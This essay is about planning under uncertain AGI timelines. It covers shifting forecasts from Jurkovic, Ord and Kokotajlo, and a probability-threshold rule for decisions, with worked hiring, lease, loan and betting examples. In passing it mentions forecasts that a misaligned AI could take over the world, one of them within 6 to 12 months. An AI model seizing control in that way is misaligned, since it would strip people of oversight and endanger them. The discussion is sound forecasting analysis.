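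Alarm among employees is harder to measure, but there is good evidence of it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter from AI company staff who wanted the government to intervene because no company could credibly slow down alone. By September, people inside OpenAI were having an "existential debate" about how fast the race could safely go, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

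Jurkovic expected government oversight "bordering on nationalization" by now. The federal government has moved some way in that direction. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Trump administration has been an "industry gatekeeper" since April, when Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do. But Anthropic was still independent enough to sell shares to the public in November. In California, where the largest American AI companies are based, Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found only one relevant safety law in force. The law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

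Jurkovic thought his numerical predictions for 2025 had held up "pretty well", although he had expected more public attention to AI and higher scores on some benchmarks. In February 2026 he added that AI progress had affected the pace of AI research and the adoption of AI less than he had expected. For anyone following his plan, that error matters more than missing a benchmark score by ten points, because the plan depends on what AI does to jobs and companies.

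### A date that moved twice in a year

In the same February note, he moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029. In November he published a sequel, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), which put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. A few days later he moved his median for AGI back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on the acceleration of research at Anthropic.

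Using his median as a deadline would have made planning difficult that year. A three-year project begun in March 2026 would finish in March 2029, which is nine months before AGI under the forecast he held in March but more than a year after it under his November forecast.

Jurkovic had good reasons for both changes, and ignoring new evidence would have been worse. But few people can start a doctorate in spring and abandon it in autumn because a research group has published a report. His advice changed less than his forecast. When his median was 2029, he wrote that he no longer endorsed the timeline but still endorsed the recommendations.

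The sequel changes the advice, telling people who work on AI risk to choose work likely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. It says that most of those in nontechnical jobs haven't done so. Following this advice means giving up much more than applying for a job early would, since it rules out nearly all training, research careers and new organisations.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people have reacted too strongly to METR's report. He accepts that AI is automating AI research at Anthropic. But he thinks that going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at nearly everything may require data from fields outside AI, which faster AI research doesn't supply. People who already believed in that obstacle have no reason to change their minds because of the report. He also suspects that part of the acceleration comes from more computing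 power for experiments.

Forecasters still disagree widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the report, in which Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, Paul Christiano warns that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and many others are sceptical.

### Ord's case for a range

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues against choosing between short and long timelines, because the evidence supports only a wide range of dates. He gives two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree a great deal, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that almost everyone who disagrees with them has worse judgment on the question. Second, many of those well-informed people have wide ranges themselves, even though they give single dates in public.

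Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take only about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

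Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, is 2038. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. In an interview with Wiblin, he gave the same median but added that "we don't know".

Ord argues that people shouldn't plan around whichever date suits them just because experts consider it possible. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. People also shouldn't wait for certainty, which will probably come too late to be useful. Ord thinks governments and most organisations should prepare more for an early arrival of AGI than they do now. But people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction, and should keep some projects that need five years or more. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* makes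 a similar complaint about plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

He uses his own career as an example. He nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, but the book went on to inspire many people to work on the largest risks. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one in five chance transformative AI arrives first. The book would therefore keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and he should still write it if it is several times as valuable as his next best project. He adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

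Ord also points out that if AGI arrives late, it will arrive in a very different world. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, perhaps because a bubble has burst, and the technology may have changed. A business that takes this seriously would avoid basing a ten-year plan on one laboratory's models.

Giving every expert's view some weight skews the range when most forecasters have been wrong in the same direction, as Todd found. He reckons that company leaders' forecasts would have done well if people had read "six months" as 6 to 18 months. That is a reason to shift the range earlier for new model abilities, but a weaker reason to do so for the transformation Ord is forecasting, which depends on much besides models.

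### Companies that plan for nothing

A manager may not know how to plan for a range of dates that runs from next year to the next century. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, noticed in 2024 that organisations with ten-year plans rarely allowed for any improvement in AI. He blamed this partly on the way people talk about superintelligence, and wrote in One Useful Thing that "nothing always wins" when managers have to choose between planning for a machine god and planning for nothing.

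He answered that companies already had to decide how existing AI would change their employees' jobs and how to deal with criminals who used it to write convincing scam emails. Few companies had properly installed the AI they could already buy, so he expected years of disruption even if the technology stopped improving.

For the longer term he recommended scenario planning, in which a company tests its strategy against several possible futures. In his four scenarios, AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially, or reaches AGI. A law firm might find that training every lawyer to use AI helps in all four, but that closing its graduate programme makes sense in only one. It can then start the training immediately, without predicting when AGI will arrive.

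A company can also prepare a response without carrying it out. As The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* puts it, "Preparation isn't execution". The law firm could decide now what it would do if an AI passed the firm's test of contract work, and spend nothing more until one did.

### A threshold instead of a date

Some preparations do cost money, and a manager needs a way to decide which are worth it. Suppose that acting early gains G if AGI arrives in time and costs L if it doesn't, both compared with carrying on as before. If p is the probability that it arrives in time, the expected result is

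pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when

p > L ÷ (L + G)

If G is 4 and L is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Someone who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in time should act, even though she thinks it probably won't.

| Gain if AGI comes | Cost if it doesn't | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |

A median date is the right guide only for the third row, where the stakes are equal. In the other rows, two forecasters with the same median may need to act differently. Suppose both have a median of 2034, but one is nearly certain that AGI will come between 2032 and 2036, while the other gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2028. If a step is worth taking only when the chance of AGI by 2028 is at least 20%, only the second forecaster should take it.

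People with different medians can also agree on what to do. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo's forecast implies more than 50% for his own, similar milestone. If both would act on any probability above 15%, they would make the same decision, although their medians are eight years apart. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if the threshold for acting lay between their two probabilities.

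The same test shows when news should change a plan. Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of 27% by 2028 was already above a 20% threshold. Someone who relied on it for a decision with that threshold therefore has no reason to change the decision after Lifland and colleagues' November estimate of 35% to 65%. A decision with a 40% threshold might need another look.

Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, proposes that everyone treat the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as their deadline. He is concerned with human extinction, so the gain from preparing in time is enormous. For ordinary business decisions, 10% is the right threshold only when the gain is nine times the cost.

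### A hire, a lease and a loan

Suppose a company needs someone to manage its customer contracts. It can hire a permanent employee or pay a contractor $30,000 more over two years. If AI takes over the work within that time, choosing the contractor saves a net $90,000 in salary and severance. The contractor is the better choice if the chance of AI taking over is above 25%, or 30 ÷ (30 + 90). For that to happen, AI must be able to do this one job and the company must trust it to, which may come before AGI or well after it. If the contractor's weaker knowledge of the customers would cost another $60,000 when AI doesn't take over, the threshold rises to 50%.

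A five-year lease has no single threshold, because the gain from flexibility depends on when the company would move out. Suppose an office costs $200,000 a year on a fixed lease from 2027 to 2031, or $250,000 a year on a lease that the company can end each December. The flexible lease costs $250,000 more if the company stays all five years. If the company would owe the full rent on the fixed lease even after moving out, the flexible lease saves $750,000 if it leaves after one year, $500,000 after two and $250,000 after three. The two leases cost the same if it leaves after four.

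| Company leaves at the end of | Saving from the flexible lease |
|---|---|
| 2027 | $750,000 |
| 2028 | $500,000 |
| 2029 | $250,000 |
| 2030 | Nothing |

The forecaster in the earlier example gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% later or never. If AGI emptied her office by the end of the year in which it arrived, the flexible lease would save her $147,500 on average. If companies needed two more years to reorganise, it would cost her an extra $112,500 on average. Her median date is the same in both cases, so the better lease depends on the delay between AGI and its effect on her own staff, which she probably knows more about than AI research.

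The loan is more dangerous. Suppose the owner of a business worth $3 million could borrow to expand before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives before the loan is due, she gains $6 million. If it doesn't, she can't repay and loses the business. The threshold probability is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. At a probability of 40%, her expected gain is $600,000, so under the rule she should borrow.

She also has a 60% chance of losing everything. The rule adds up gains and losses as if she could make many such bets and receive the average result, but after the first loss she has nothing left to bet. If she took three such loans in a row, she would have about a 6% chance of keeping the business.

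If losing L would ruin her, she has to reduce the size of the bet as well as check its odds. The Kelly rule sets that size as a fraction of her wealth. Here the possible gain is twice the possible loss, so the fraction is 0.4 − 0.6 ÷ 2, or 10%. That is about $300,000, so she should borrow only as much as would leave her that much worse off if AGI doesn't come. The Kelly fraction falls to zero exactly at the threshold, so the rule for how much to bet is consistent with the rule for whether to bet at all.

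Most of Jurkovic's original advice passes both tests easily. Applying early for a better job has such a small L that it makes sense even if there is only a 5% chance of AGI arriving soon. Abandoning a degree or spending retirement savings makes sense only if the probability is much higher and there is a way to recover if the forecast is wrong.

### Why bets on AGI are hard to price

A public bet seems a good way to test whether forecasters believe their own dates. Soon after Jurkovic published his plan, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet that superintelligence, as the forecasting site Metaculus defines it, would not arrive by the end of 2027. Jurkovic replied that his median date for superintelligence was mid-2029. He expected AGI sooner, but thought that treaties, pauses, sabotage or war might then delay superintelligence. The commenter proposed changing the bet's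 date to mid-2029.

Jurkovic declined. He doubted that such a bet made sense when nobody knew whether, after superintelligence, people would be alive, money would have value or anyone would honour agreements. The commenter then offered a later deadline, the end of 2029, with $10,000 on each side, adjusted for inflation.

The threshold rule shows why he could refuse and still believe his forecast. Let v be what a dollar won after superintelligence is worth to him, compared with a dollar he would lose if it didn't come, allowing for the chance that nobody pays. For a bet at even odds, G is v × $10,000 and L is $10,000, so he should accept only if

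p > 1 ÷ (1 + v)

| Value of a dollar won after superintelligence | Probability needed to accept |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% |
| $0.50 | 67% |
| $0.10 | 91% |

At his median date, his chance of winning was 50% by definition, so the bet was fair only if he expected money to be just as useful after superintelligence as before. He had said he didn't. If the extra six months in the second offer raised his chance to 55%, he would still have needed a dollar won to be worth at least 82% as much to him as a dollar lost. The commenter recognised part of the problem and suggested moving the date further to allow for the risk of extinction.

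The sceptic could instead pay first. Suppose he gives the believer $10,000 now and gets back $20,000 at the end of 2029 if superintelligence hasn't arrived. She can use the money while it is certainly worth something. But he has to trust her to keep $20,000 available in case the world doesn't change completely, even though she expects it to. She might also do better borrowing from a bank. If she turned out to be wrong, she would owe about $14,700 after five years at 8% interest, instead of $20,000. The commenter mentioned that some people recommend bank loans for this reason. Jurkovic thought people in AI safety should probably avoid the debt because of security clearances.

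Bettors also have to agree on an event that an outsider can check, and it may not be the one they disagree about. After Scott Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, a reader offered him three-to-one odds that knowledge-work employment would not collapse by the end of that year. Those odds are fair for an event with a 25% chance. But Alexander expects companies to take years to replace workers after AGI arrives, so he could be right about AGI and still lose the bet.

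People who expect AGI soon, and who think money will matter less after it arrives, will want better odds to bet on an early date than their forecasts alone would justify. The odds in betting markets may therefore imply later dates than the bettors expect.
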